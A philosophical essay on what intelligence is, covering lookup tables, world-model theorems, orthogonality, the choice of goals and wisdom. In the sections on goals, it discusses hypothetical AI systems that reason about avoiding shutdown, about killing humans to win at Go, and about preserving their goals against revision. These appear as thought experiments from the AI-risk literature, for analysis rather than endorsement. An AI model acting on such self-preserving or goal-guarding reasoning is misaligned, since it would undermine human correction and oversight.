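The coin game suggests that the variety that matters is what an agent has to find out and respond to, rather than the number of environments. A player who knows that the coins are fair can guess one head every time, and a player who knows that they are biased can guess two, so neither has to respond to anything. A player gains by watching the coins only in the joined game, because she doesn't know at the start which game she is in.

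This explains why some long lists of environments add nothing. A thousand rooms where the same button always gives the reward are no harder than one such room. It also explains why the bee does better than the label "specialist" suggests, since getting home requires different responses on different days. Deep Blue also does fairly well by this standard. No sequence of moves fixed in advance would beat a strong opponent, so it has to respond to an immense variety of positions. But it never has to find out the rules or the aim of the game.

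What an agent has to find out depends on what it already knows, so judging the variety of its environments also means judging how new they are to it. To measure novelty, we have to decide whose history counts. A newly hatched sea turtle has never seen a beach, yet it crawls toward the water. The situation is new to the turtle but not to its lineage. Chollet raises the same issue for machines when he asks whether a situation is new to the system's developer as well as to the system. The turtle and Deep Blue both handle novel situations all the time if only the individual's history counts, but far fewer if the history of the lineage or the developer counts as well.

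The second choice fits our judgements better, but it makes intelligence harder to measure, because a tester would need to know what evolution or the developer had prepared the agent for. Guanghan Ning faced this problem with Opus 5. Its results were consistent with training on puzzle games, but he could not confirm that it had been trained on them.

A strict demand for novelty also implies, awkwardly, that a doctor who recognises a rare disease at once because she has seen it before shows less intelligence than a colleague who has to puzzle it out. Gignac and Szodorai can answer that they are defining a *capacity*, which the doctor keeps even when she doesn't need it. That seems right, and it means that an agent can be intelligent even when its performance on a familiar task is poor evidence of that.

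### A table that answers everything

Every proposal so far relies on what agents do or how they came to be able to do it. To test whether behaviour is enough for intelligence, Ned Block imagined a conversation machine that looks up every reply in a table.

Such a table would need an entry for every possible course of a conversation. If a judge makes twenty remarks and chooses each from a thousand sensible possibilities, there are $1000^{20} = 10^{60}$ possible conversations, roughly ten billion times the number of atoms in the earth. But Block's argument requires only that the table be logically possible, and it is.

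The problem is quite severe for universal intelligence, because a finite table could come as close as we like to AIXI's score, even though no computer can run AIXI. The total reward in any environment is at most 1, so the reward an agent can still expect after round $m$ shrinks toward zero as $m$ grows. If $m is large enough, a table that copies the best policy for the first $m$ rounds therefore loses very little, whatever it does afterwards.

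Legg and Hutter accept this, saying they "simply do not care" whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. They give the same answer to John Searle, who argued that a system could handle Chinese perfectly without understanding a word. Their score already includes any understanding that measurably affects performance in some environment, and they doubt that anyone can say what understanding is if it has no such effect.

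Requiring novelty doesn't clearly exclude the table either. Its replies depend on everything that has happened so far, so from the outside it seems to learn. After a long run of heads, its reply would be two heads, the same as the tally-keeper's. The table fails the requirement only if we count the history of whoever filled it in, since that person had to anticipate every situation.

### Should efficiency count?

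Many people would rather exclude the table because of its size. Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) quotes several AI researchers whose definitions limit the resources used. Ray Kurzweil's refers to the optimal use of "limited resources", including time, and Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum's requires rapidly finding an adequate solution in an immense search space. Yudkowsky suggests measuring optimisation power and dividing it by the resources used. By this standard, natural selection is very stupid because it needed an enormous number of trials to produce wings and eyes.

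Legg and Hutter think adding a resource limit to the definition of intelligence is either unnecessary or wrong. If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent already faces them and the definition needn't mention them. If they aren't, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computation, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also imagine a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a human, and argue that its smaller brain would be no reason to call it more intelligent than a human. They propose treating "efficiency of intelligence" as a separate quantity, and note that agents that learn quickly from little data already score higher on their measure.

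The rat is a good objection to dividing scores by resources, and the earlier example with four environments gives another. The repeat-or-switch rule scored about 89% of the two-step learner's total. If we divide by memory, the rule comes first as long as it uses less than 89% of the learner's memory, and it surely uses far less. Dividing by resources excludes the gigantic table, but it also ranks very simple agents first, which defeats the purpose if efficiency was introduced to separate sophisticated agents from simple ones.

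Comparing what agents achieve with the same budget of time and memory works better than using a ratio. The rat and the human then tie, the repeat-or-switch rule still does worse than the learner, and the table doesn't fit within any feasible budget. The computer scientist David Dowe similarly suggested that the Turing test require the machine to have a *compressed* representation of its subject. A budget has much the same effect, because an agent that can't store every answer has to work answers out from something smaller.

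### Must a versatile agent have a model of the world?

A world model is an obvious candidate for that smaller thing. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that agents can do without one, because the world is its own best model and an agent can keep looking at it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent that can reach enough different goals must have one.

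According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people apply the term "world model" to learned simulators and video generators, among other things. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of the probability $p$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, for every combination of state, action and next state.

They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the probabilities of moving between states never change and that there are at least two actions. The agent sees which state it is in and doesn't act at random. It receives its goal as an instruction rather than learning it from rewards. An instruction can require a certain state or action now, next or eventually, and it can combine such requirements in sequence or as alternatives. A maintenance robot, for example,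 might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of requirements in its longest sequence.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Given all this, anyone who can observe what the agent does under different instructions can calculate, for each probability $p$, an estimate $\hat{p}$ that satisfies

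$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose the true probability is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.1. For an agent that can handle goals of depth 2, the error could be as large as 0.75, so the estimate is worthless. At depth 101 the error is at most 0.075, and at depth 10,001 it is at most 0.0075. Rare events are harder to estimate. If the true probability is 0.001, the error at depth 101 could be as large as about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. So an agent can be competent in this sense and still know very little about unlikely events.

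#### How the proof works

The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose we want to know how likely a push is to open a sticky door, and we can only give the agent instructions and watch. We tell it to push the door ten separate times and give it two ways to succeed. It can first raise its left arm, in which case the door must open at most $k$ times, or its right arm, in which case the door must open more than $k$ times.

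A competent agent has to pick the likelier alternative. If the door opens 70% of the time, the chance of at most six openings in ten pushes is 0.35 and the chance of at most seven is 0.62. So the agent raises its right arm when $k$ is 6 and its left arm when $k$ is 7. We can infer from this switch that the probability is about 0.7, without the agent ever stating it. A less competent agent with $\delta = 0.4$ might not switch until $k$ is 8, but the error shrinks with more pushes. We can recover the whole model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and result.

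Richens and colleagues prove a contrasting result for short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only what happens immediately after their next action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices put no useful limits on any of the probabilities, because it needs to know which action is best now but not how likely that action is to work. World models therefore become necessary only when goals have several steps.

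They also tested the procedure on trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and they improved at about the rate the theorem predicts as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small artificial environment.

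#### How much the theorem shows

The theorem is about many goals in *one* environment. Versatility within a single environment is enough to require a model, which fits the conclusion that the number of environments is the wrong thing to count. Adapting to changes in the environment requires more. Richens and colleagues compare their result with an earlier theorem, in which Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent that copes with enough such changes must have learned what causes what. Suppose a light and a buzzer always come on together. An agent can reach its goals without knowing which one triggers the other, until someone disconnects one of them.

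It is also a more substantial result than the older "good regulator theorem", which people often cite to claim that anything controlling a system must be a model of it. As Richens and colleagues explain, that theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller doesn't act at random. Its "model" could be a rule to take the same action in every state.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes several of the assumptions. Agents that act partly at random must still encode a model, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. Above that, an agent could choose between the two bets by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. The paper also shows that simpler bets are enough. For example, the agent might bet either that the door will open on its next try or that it will stay shut on each of the next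 $s$ tries. If an optimal agent prefers betting on three failures in a row to betting on one success, but prefers betting on one success to betting on four failures in a row, the door's probability of opening must lie between about 0.276 and 0.318.

His extension to agents that can't see the full state also makes the result look less impressive. For these agents, a policy that makes the right first choice and then moves at random is optimal for the goals in the proof. Cifuentes remarks that such an agent needs to understand only the arithmetic of which bet is likelier to succeed. It can even achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Containing a world model, in this sense, can therefore mean little more than knowing the odds. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it would no longer need to know the underlying world, and a penalty for taking too long might make the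 result false.

The theorem also doesn't show that the agent *uses* its model when planning. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes one. Block's table would therefore pass, because a table that gave a competent response to every instruction would encode the probability of every transition, and anyone could recover those probabilities with the same bets. But the number of possible goals grows so fast with depth that such a table soon becomes impossible to store, whereas a model of the environment in the experiment needs at most 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities. An agent with limited memory and many multi-step goals therefore has a strong reason to keep something like the model and work out its responses from that. This reason doesn't apply to an agent that pursues one goal, a step at a time.

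## Is choosing goals part of intelligence?

Richens and colleagues gave their agents goals as instructions, and Legg and Hutter's agents learn theirs from rewards, so neither kind of agent decides what is worth doing. The pebble-sorter does decide, and many people would say he decides stupidly, however ingenious his methods are. Whether this is a criticism of his intelligence depends partly on what we mean by "choosing a goal", which can refer to at least four activities.

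### Four kinds of goal choice

All four come up in the pebble-sorter's work:

- *Picking an instrumental goal*, one that an agent pursues because it serves another goal. He needs better scales, so he sets out to earn the money for them.
- *Working out a goal that someone else has set.* He hires an assistant but explains nothing, and only nods or frowns at the results. The assistant has to work out what he wants.
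- *Making a vague goal precise.* "Sort the pebbles by weight" doesn't say whether to weigh them wet or dry, or whether a worn lump of brick is a pebble. He has to decide.
- *Adopting or revising a final goal*, one that an agent pursues for its own sake. At sixty, he wonders whether to give up pebbles and do something else with the rest of his life.

A definition based on achieving goals already gives credit for choosing good instrumental goals. For example, the agent that climbs the playground slide outscores the one that rests at the bottom. The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls skill at finding the right instrumental goals "a hallmark of intelligence".

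The definition also covers working out a goal that someone else has set. The assistant has to do this, as do agents in the formal framework, which receive rewards but no explanation, and players of ARC-AGI-3, who have to discover what counts as winning. Legg and Hutter warn that reward-based tests mix two abilities, solving the task and learning what the task is. A dog that ignores a lever may be unable to press it, or may not have discovered that pressing it brings food. Both failures lower the score, which seems fair for a general measure but makes a low score hard to interpret.

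Vague goals never arise in the formal framework, because every reward is a definite number, but they are common outside it. If a client asks an architect for a comfortable kitchen and will recognise one when she sees it, the architect can get it wrong, so he is again working out someone else's goal. Someone sorting pebbles by weight has no such client to decide whether wet pebbles should be weighed wet or dry. Weighing them dry may be more convenient, but both methods fit "sort by weight" equally well. If the sorter simply picks one, he adds to his final goal, and we can't use the original goal to judge whether he chose well.

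### Why the reward sits in the environment

In the formal definition, the environment issues the reward and so fixes the goal. Legg and Hutter have a good reason for not letting the agent control the reward. A perfect agent with complete control could give itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to a person taking drugs. An agent whose only rule was to award itself the full reward at the start would get the maximum score in every environment and outscore even AIXI.

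As noted in the section on scoring, they admit that a separate goal system would be more accurate. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) make a similar point as a criticism, arguing that the environment doesn't really give rewards and that its states are only more or less favourable relative to what the agent wants.

A separate goal system would improve the model, but the score still wouldn't reflect the choice of goals, because the agent couldn't alter the rewards it received. Its choice would matter only if it could set up the goal system itself. The tester would then need something other than reward to judge goal systems, since otherwise the best one would be one that always gave the maximum reward.

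Putting the goal in the environment also means that a capable agent with strong goals of its own can get a low score. Suppose someone invites the pebble-sorter to play the two-coin game. He cares only about pebbles, can't spend the coins on scales, and guesses at random to get it over with. With fair coins he earns an average of 33 cents a round instead of 50. A tester might conclude that he can't work out the odds. The informal definition refers to an agent's *ability* to achieve goals, and he has that ability, but the formal score measures it only in agents that accept the goals the tester sets. This doesn't matter much for a program built to maximise reward, but with people and animals the tester has to find a reward they want.

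### Intelligence as skill with means

The case for leaving final goals out of intelligence usually starts with David Hume. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) summarises his view that beliefs can't motivate anyone to act without some desire. Reasoning may convince the pebble-sorter that pebbles will never make him rich or loved, but this gives him a motive to stop only if he wants to be rich or loved.

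Classical decision theory makes the same division. An agent assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and picks the action with the highest sum. If one beach offers an 80% chance of 1,000 new pebbles and another a 30% chance of 2,000, the sorter should go to the first, because it yields 800 pebbles on average and the second yields 600. The same calculation would apply to a doctor if the numbers were patients cured. The theory doesn't determine whether pebbles or patients matter more. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, cite a puzzled remark by O. B. Vassend that the literature seems to have completely neglected the updating of utilities, although nothing in the formal theory prevents it.

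Bostrom turned the division into the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. For example, an extremely capable agent could want only to count grains of sand or make paperclips. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated motives, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

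Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means to an end. He illustrates this with Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday, even though he will mind the agony as much as anyone would when Tuesday comes. Parfit considers this preference irrational. Bostrom can agree and still call the man highly intelligent, because the man could be superb at planning even if he lacked some other part of rationality.

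For the same reason, Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs about what is good motivate people by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might even be so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as a belief or a desire.

None of this shows that we *should* define intelligence as skill at finding means to ends. Bostrom uses that definition, and the thesis follows from it much more easily than it would if intelligence included choosing good ends. He chose it mainly because he wants to predict what different systems would do, and a system can be powerful whether or not its goals are rational or moral. In Carnap's terms, this is a good argument from fruitfulness, because a word that covered both ability and good aims would make it harder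 to describe a capable agent with terrible aims.

However, the thesis isn't true merely by definition, since skill at achieving goals might always bring certain goals with it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people defend the thesis as a theoretical possibility and then use it as though it made hostile AI likely. That criticism is fair, and Bostrom says in a footnote that a combination can be logically possible without being easy to build. But the possibility is enough for a definition of intelligence, because if a brilliant mind could have a worthless aim even once, being brilliant is not the same thing as having good aims.

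*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation on biological grounds, arguing that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This seems right about where goals come from. Bostrom also expects that any evolved alien would probably care about things like food, injury and offspring, but he thinks an artificial mind need not care about any of them. Evolution also doesn't guarantee that an individual's final goals will be sensible. The pebble-sorter has the same evolutionary history as everyone else, and so do real people who devote their lives to equally odd pursuits.

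### Deliberating about ends

Philosophers including Aurel Kolnai, David Wiggins and Henry Richardson have argued that people deliberate about ends as well as means. Everyday experience seems to support them. Suppose a woman wants to be a concert pianist and to bring up her children herself, but can't do both. She might recall which days of practice she enjoyed, talk to a pianist who is never at home, and notice that she dreads performing. Eventually she decides that she wants a life with music in it, and that teaching would give her one.

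She has weighed evidence and discovered something, and she could have done it carelessly. A definition of intelligence that ignored this would be odd by Carnap's criterion of similarity. But it isn't clear that she changed a final goal. She may have worked out what she wanted all along, or made a vague wish precise. Bostrom suggests that people often let their final goals drift because they don't know exactly what those goals are. If so, much of what we call deliberating about ends is working out what we want, and someone who regards intelligence as skill with means can count it as intelligence.

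Müller and Cannon argue that goal choice has a larger role in intelligence. They think general intelligence includes the ability to move between *frames*, where a frame is roughly the set of things an agent treats as relevant to its problem. A chess program's frame contains only the board. An adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. She may also stop playing because something more important has come up. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

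These are good examples of intelligence, but they don't show anyone revising a final goal. The general gives up the battle because she wants to win the war, and the adult gives up winning because she wants a pleasant afternoon with the child. Both drop a narrow goal because they remember a wider one. This is skill with instrumental goals, and it raises an agent's score under Legg and Hutter's definition whenever reward depends on the wider goal.

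### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

Müller and Cannon use the distinction to criticise a well-known argument that AI threatens humanity's existence. Its first premise is that machines far more intelligent than people are a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon think each premise is true in one sense of "intelligence", but that the sense changes between them. In the first, "intelligence" means having a mind like ours, only much better at virtually everything, which should include thinking about ethics. The second needs the narrower, instrumental sense.

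Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who worry about such machines readily suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", or that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that it would conclude "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." Müller and Cannon call this distinction arbitrary, because a program that can think beyond the game about its power supply could presumably also think about its goal.

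This matters for the definition of intelligence as well as the risk. If they are right, an agent that does well in a wide enough range of environments will also be able to reconsider its final goals, and instrumental intelligence is only a limited form of intelligence.

Häggström replies that the program could consider those thoughts, but that considering a claim is different from accepting it. He adds "The moon is made of green cheese" to the list. A more intelligent agent is less likely to accept that claim, because it is false. The same reasoning applies to the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. If the agent measures utility only by games of Go won, and killing all humans doesn't change the number of wins, its utility is zero. The claim is then false by the agent's own standard, so an agent that reasons well rejects it.

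He also explains why an agent that reflected on its final goal would rarely change it. Suppose a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only criterion for "better" is the number of paperclips. Switching goals would almost always mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

There are exceptions, because an agent can sometimes serve its current goals by changing them. In Häggström's example, a more powerful machine captures the paperclip-maker and can read its goals directly. If the paperclip-maker changes its goal to preserving ecosystems, the captor will create and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, about the size of a mountain. If the paperclip-maker refuses, the captor will destroy it, along with every paperclip the captor comes across. On the standard theories of rational choice,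 the paperclip-maker agrees and rewrites its goal. In a more ordinary case from Bostrom, an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others who can inspect its goals will trust it.

So agents can revise their final goals well or badly even if intelligence is only skill at choosing means to a goal. The revision is judged by the old goal, and the paperclip-maker's decision is good because it leads to more paperclips.

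The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't see that some other goal was worthier than making paperclips, and switch to it. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never really been to maximise paperclips. It must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then switch". This answer is too easy, because we can describe any change of goal as obedience to a more complicated goal that was there from the start, and then nothing an agent did could ever count as revising a final goal for the better. Häggström later admitted that his answer is a little circular, since it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible.

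His reply to the charge of switching senses still seems successful, because it describes an agent that can think about anything, including ethics, and has no reason to give up its goal. The reply works less well for people, who rarely have a single, explicit final goal. Häggström suggests that human flexibility about goals may be a symptom of confusion, and says that one of the best human approximations to the machine's dedication is a drug addict who robs his poor old mother for the next dose. That is consistent, but hardly anyone would pick the addict as an example of clear thinking, so the instrumental sense departs somewhat from ordinary usage.

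### Goals that form along with the agent

The pianist and the paperclip-maker both start with goals. Weinbaum and Veitas argue that giving an agent a goal already gives it a problem, and that general intelligence begins earlier, when the problem takes shape. They would ask what it means to *become* intelligent rather than what it means to *be* intelligent. Their "open-ended intelligence" is a process of self-organisation in which the agent, its boundary with the environment and its goals all form gradually.

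They argue that no goal could be general enough to avoid the problem. A universal goal that included every possible goal would give an agent no direction, because whatever the agent did to achieve some of these goals would harm its chances of achieving others. An agent has to acquire a particular point of view before it can act intelligently, and the standard definition ignores how that happens.

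This isn't a problem for Legg and Hutter's score, which gives the agent one goal at a time and averages over many of them. Weinbaum and Veitas also say that the definition excludes environments with other intelligent agents, whose goals may emerge only as they interact. That seems too strong, because an environment can contain other learners that respond to everything the agent has done, as long as a computer could work out the probabilities of their responses.

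But they do identify something the definition leaves out. A newborn has no plan to be a violinist, but at twenty she may care about little else. It is hard to believe that she was born with some goal that the violin turned out to serve best. Her goals formed as she grew up, with help from a teacher, a borrowed instrument and a good deal of chance.

Calling this process intelligence is hard to justify. A whirlpool also organises itself and keeps a boundary with the surrounding water, so self-organisation can't be enough. To say that one child's goals formed more intelligently than another's, we would also need a way to compare the goals or how they formed. Weinbaum and Veitas accept that their concept "can never be spoken of clearly" and present it as a complement to the usual one. It does badly as a definition by Carnap's criterion of exactness. It is more useful as a reminder that the origin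 of goals needs to be explained, even if not by a measure of intelligence.

### Does general intelligence require autonomy?

The dispute moved from imaginary machines to existing ones in February 2026, when Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, that some AI systems are already generally intelligent. One objection is that these systems don't set their own goals. In a passage that a reader quotes under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen and colleagues concede that the language models of the time don't form independent goals, and that even programs that write software on their own typically start only when a user gives them a task. But they maintain that "intelligence does not require autonomy". The oracle at Delphi, if we think of it as a system that accurately answers any question it is asked,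 would count as intelligent even though it never acts on its own initiative.

The reader, Will Conner, wanted more of an argument. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in novel situations and pursue them adaptively. He also complains that the commentary answers the wrong claim. As he reports it, the commentary says that autonomy is not *constitutive* of intelligence (part of what intelligence is), whereas the critics claim that autonomy is *necessary* for general intelligence. Oxygen, for example, is necessary for an ordinary fire but not constitutive of it.

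The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because "forming new goals" can mean forming instrumental ones. Suppose someone asks the oracle for a proof that no mathematician has found. It has to set itself intermediate results to prove, notice which of them don't help, and replace them. So even an oracle needs to form goals in novel situations, but it doesn't need an opinion about which theorems are worth proving. Similarly, an employee who solves every problem her manager brings her, but never looks for one herself, may be lazy or obedient but no less clever.

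Initiative can still matter under a definition based on breadth of environments. In many environments, nobody tells the agent what to do, and it has to notice problems itself, such as a leaking roof. A system that only waits for instructions would score lower there because it would fail to get the reward, not because it lacked goals of its own.

*A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) groups several of these abilities under "goal-directed autonomy", which covers formulating objectives, planning and adapting actions, and sticking to a goal over time. It reports that goal formulation in AI systems remains largely domain-specific and lacks the "intrinsic drives" that open-ended exploration requires. Being limited to particular domains is clearly a lack of breadth, but lacking intrinsic drives is less obviously a defect, since AIXI explores without them.

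*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats autonomy as separate from flexibility and scalability. It predicts that living organisms, even inflexible ones, will score highly on autonomy because they regulate themselves and serve their own needs. The oracle, by contrast, is very flexible in the questions it can answer but has no needs. If a system can have either autonomy or flexibility without the other, it makes more sense to measure them separately than to require one as proof of the other. Whether a single cell has goals in any serious sense is a separate question.

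### What standard could a score use?

A tester who wants to mark the pebble-sorter down for caring about pebbles has to be able to say that some final goals are better choices than others. Müller and Cannon write that, on the instrumental view, comparing two utility functions would take a "superior goal" that makes one of them better. They object that people who conclude that goals can't be compared have neither openly stated nor justified this assumption. That is fair, but anyone who wants to compare goals also has to name a standard.

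We could judge a goal by something else the agent wants. The sorter's sister might remind him that, at twenty, he hoped to do something people would remember. If he still hopes for that, sorting pebbles is a mistake, because it is a poor way to be remembered. In that case, sorting pebbles was never his only final goal. He chose it as a means to being remembered, and a definition based on achieving goals already counts this as a failure. We could judge the goal of being remembered by a further goal, but eventually we reach a goal that he doesn't want for the sake of anything else.

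False beliefs work in much the same way. Suppose he sorts the pebbles because he thinks their weights spell out a message from his dead brother. That belief is unintelligent, and he would stop sorting if someone convinced him there was no message. His mistake was about the world, not about what matters. Many aims that look stupid probably rest on mistakes like this one, which may be why it feels natural to call the aims themselves stupid.

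Coherence is another possible standard. Müller and Cannon say that one of the thoughts their Go program should be able to have is "Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones". Suppose the sorter prefers pebbles to carving driftwood, driftwood to watching birds, and watching birds to pebbles. If he pays a pound each time he switches to something he prefers, three switches bring him back to where he started, three pounds poorer. We don't need a theory of value to see that something has gone wrong, because he has lost money and gained nothing by his own standards.

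But the original pebble-sorter has no such problem, because he consistently wants one thing. A test of coherence might even favour him over most people, since having only one goal is the easiest way to avoid conflicts between goals. The generalist, with a job, children, a bicycle and a language to learn, has such conflicts every day. Parfit's man is consistent too, as long as he always applies his exception.

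A more demanding test of coherence would also compare a person's aims with his judgements about other people. If the sorter thinks his neighbour has wasted her life counting bricks, he should probably question whether sorting pebbles is worthwhile. This test could identify quite a lot of ordinary foolishness, since most of us have opinions about what makes other people's lives go well. But it depends on his having such opinions, and it would reveal no inconsistency if he sincerely admired the neighbour.

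Judging how he chose, which might seem fairer than judging what he chose, also requires a standard. Someone who tried twenty occupations before settling on pebbles appears to have chosen more intelligently than someone who picked up the first stone he saw and considered nothing else, but we have to explain why exploring alternatives is better. If it helps him find something that will satisfy him, the standard is a further goal. If it reveals conflicts among his wishes, the standard is coherence. If it makes him more likely to discover what is truly worth doing, some things have to be truly worth doing.

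The remaining claim is that some ends are better in themselves. On this view, forty years of sorting pebbles is a waste even if the sorter is well informed, consistent and content. Most people probably believe something like this, and they may well be right. But to include it in a score, a tester needs a list of worthwhile ends or a rule for producing one. The tester would have to decide, for example, whether it is a waste to spend forty years praying in a monastery or proving a theorem that nobody will ever use. Two testers who agreed about everything the agent could do might still give it very different scores because they disagreed about ethics. Choosing weights for environments already involves some judgement of this kind, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued, but a tester has to choose some weights and doesn't have to grade people's final goals.

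Another question is why failing to see what is worthwhile would be a failure of *intelligence*. Häggström lists three things that would have to be true for a superintelligent machine to give up making paperclips on moral grounds: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that knows them must act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds. Stuart Armstrong suggested to him that there are intermediate possibilities in which reflection would rule out many goals without leading every agent to the same one.

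Grading the pebble-sorter's choice of goal requires slightly less. Some goals have to be better than others, and he has to be able to find out which by thinking, but he doesn't have to act on what he finds. If he realises that he ought to be helping at the hospital and goes back to the beach anyway, people would usually call this weakness of will, and they wouldn't need to think him any less intelligent.

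The case is hardest if he reasons very well about everything else but still can't see why the hospital matters more than the pebbles. If more thinking would eventually show him, he has so far failed to work something out, and what he lacked seems to be intelligence. If no amount of thinking would show him, he is missing some other faculty, as Bostrom suggests an agent might, and that faculty may be closer to what people call wisdom.

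## Is wisdom part of intelligence?

If the pebble-sorter could never see why the hospital matters more than the pebbles, most people would probably call him clever but unwise. How much we can learn from this depends on what wisdom is. Psychologists have studied it for about thirty years without settling on a definition. *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2023) finds almost as many concepts of wisdom as research teams. These concepts differ a lot in what they add to the ability to achieve goals, and some add surprisingly little.

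### Picking the right goals

The most direct proposal is that wisdom is skill in choosing goals. In *The Ghost in the Machine*, a 2018 talk, the AI researcher Joscha Bach distinguishes three abilities that people often confuse. Intelligence is the ability to make models, being smart is the ability to reach your goals, and being wise is the ability to choose the right ones. He made the same distinctions in an interview, Greenberg and Bach's *Is the universe a computer?* (2022), and added that many irrational people are highly intelligent.

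In these terms, Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence is a definition of smartness. Someone who understands why a business failed but never uses that knowledge would be intelligent without being smart. The pebble-sorter lacks wisdom, but he is smart and presumably intelligent too, since he needs a good model of scales and beaches.

This is a tidy division of terms, but it depends almost entirely on what "right" means, which Bach doesn't explain in the talk. If the right goals are those that serve some further goal, choosing them is part of being smart, but if they are right in themselves, wisdom needs a standard for judging final goals.

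Wise goals may often take in other people and the distant future, but their breadth isn't what makes them wise, so we can't avoid that problem by defining wise goals as broad ones. This definition would be easier to apply, because we can often tell how many people a goal concerns and for how long. But it would count a dictator's plan for a thousand-year empire as wise, and it would leave out a man's decision to spend the afternoon with a dying friend.

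### A high average

In *Is It Worth Being Wise?* (2007), the programmer and essayist Paul Graham says he thinks "wise" and "smart" both mean that someone knows what to do. The difference is that a wise person does well overall, across all situations, while a smart person does spectacularly well in a few. He doesn't mention the choice of goals.

Graham prefers this explanation to two more familiar ones. The first is that wisdom deals with human problems and intelligence with abstract ones, which doesn't fit an engineer who is wise about which structures tend to fail. The second is that wisdom comes from experience, which doesn't explain why people with equal experience aren't equally wise. His account explains why both ideas seem plausible. Human problems are the most common kind, so nobody can have a high average without being good at them, and experience raises the average more than the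 peaks.

On this account, wisdom is a kind of breadth. Universal intelligence is a weighted average across environments, so it is closer to what Graham calls wisdom than to what he calls smartness. In the earlier example with four environments, the chess specialist is smarter by Graham's test because it scores perfectly where the others score zero, but the two-step learner is wiser because its unweighted average is higher.

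Calling a program that remembers two steps "wise" sounds absurd, partly because of how much weight different situations get. Graham's average covers the situations that people meet in life, and the program would fail nearly all of them. The generalist with a job, children and a bicycle scores well on that average, while the composer who can't feed himself scores badly.

Graham also concludes that "wisdom" doesn't name a single quality, because people have high averages for many reasons, including self-discipline, experience and empathy. This seems right if a high average is all we mean by the word, but it doesn't settle whether the pebble-sorter is wise. If the right choice is the one that best serves a person's own aims, he could be very wise, provided that he also copes well in situations away from the beach. Graham says that for Confucius and Socrates the right choice had to be *morally*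 right. That would exclude some choices that serve a person's aims, but we would again need a standard.

### The common good and the limits of knowledge

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) summarises the psychologist Robert Sternberg's balance theory, which defines wisdom as using knowledge and skill to achieve the common good. Guided by positive ethical values, a wise person balances her own interests against those of other people and society, and the short term against the long term. Someone who spends forty years sorting pebbles is unwise on this account, even if he never makes a mistake, because the sorting does nothing for the common good.

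Other accounts are about understanding. The philosopher Robert Nozick took wisdom to be an understanding of what is important, which must inform how a person thinks and acts. A group led by Paul Baltes at the Max Planck Institute in Berlin defined it as expertise in the practical matters of life. By their definition, wise people know a lot about human nature and how to handle difficulties, take context into account, tolerate values that differ from their own, and can manage uncertainty. Igor Grossmann and his co-authors treat wisdom as a set of strategies for reasoning about conflicts, such as admitting the limits of one's knowledge, taking other people's perspectives and looking for a compromise.

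The Berlin and Grossmann accounts don't specify which ends to pursue. A wise adviser in the Berlin sense might hesitate to tell the sorter that he is wasting his life, because she tolerates other people's values. Sternberg's wise person would have less reason to hesitate. So two of the best-known psychological accounts of wisdom could lead to quite different advice in the case we hoped wisdom would settle.

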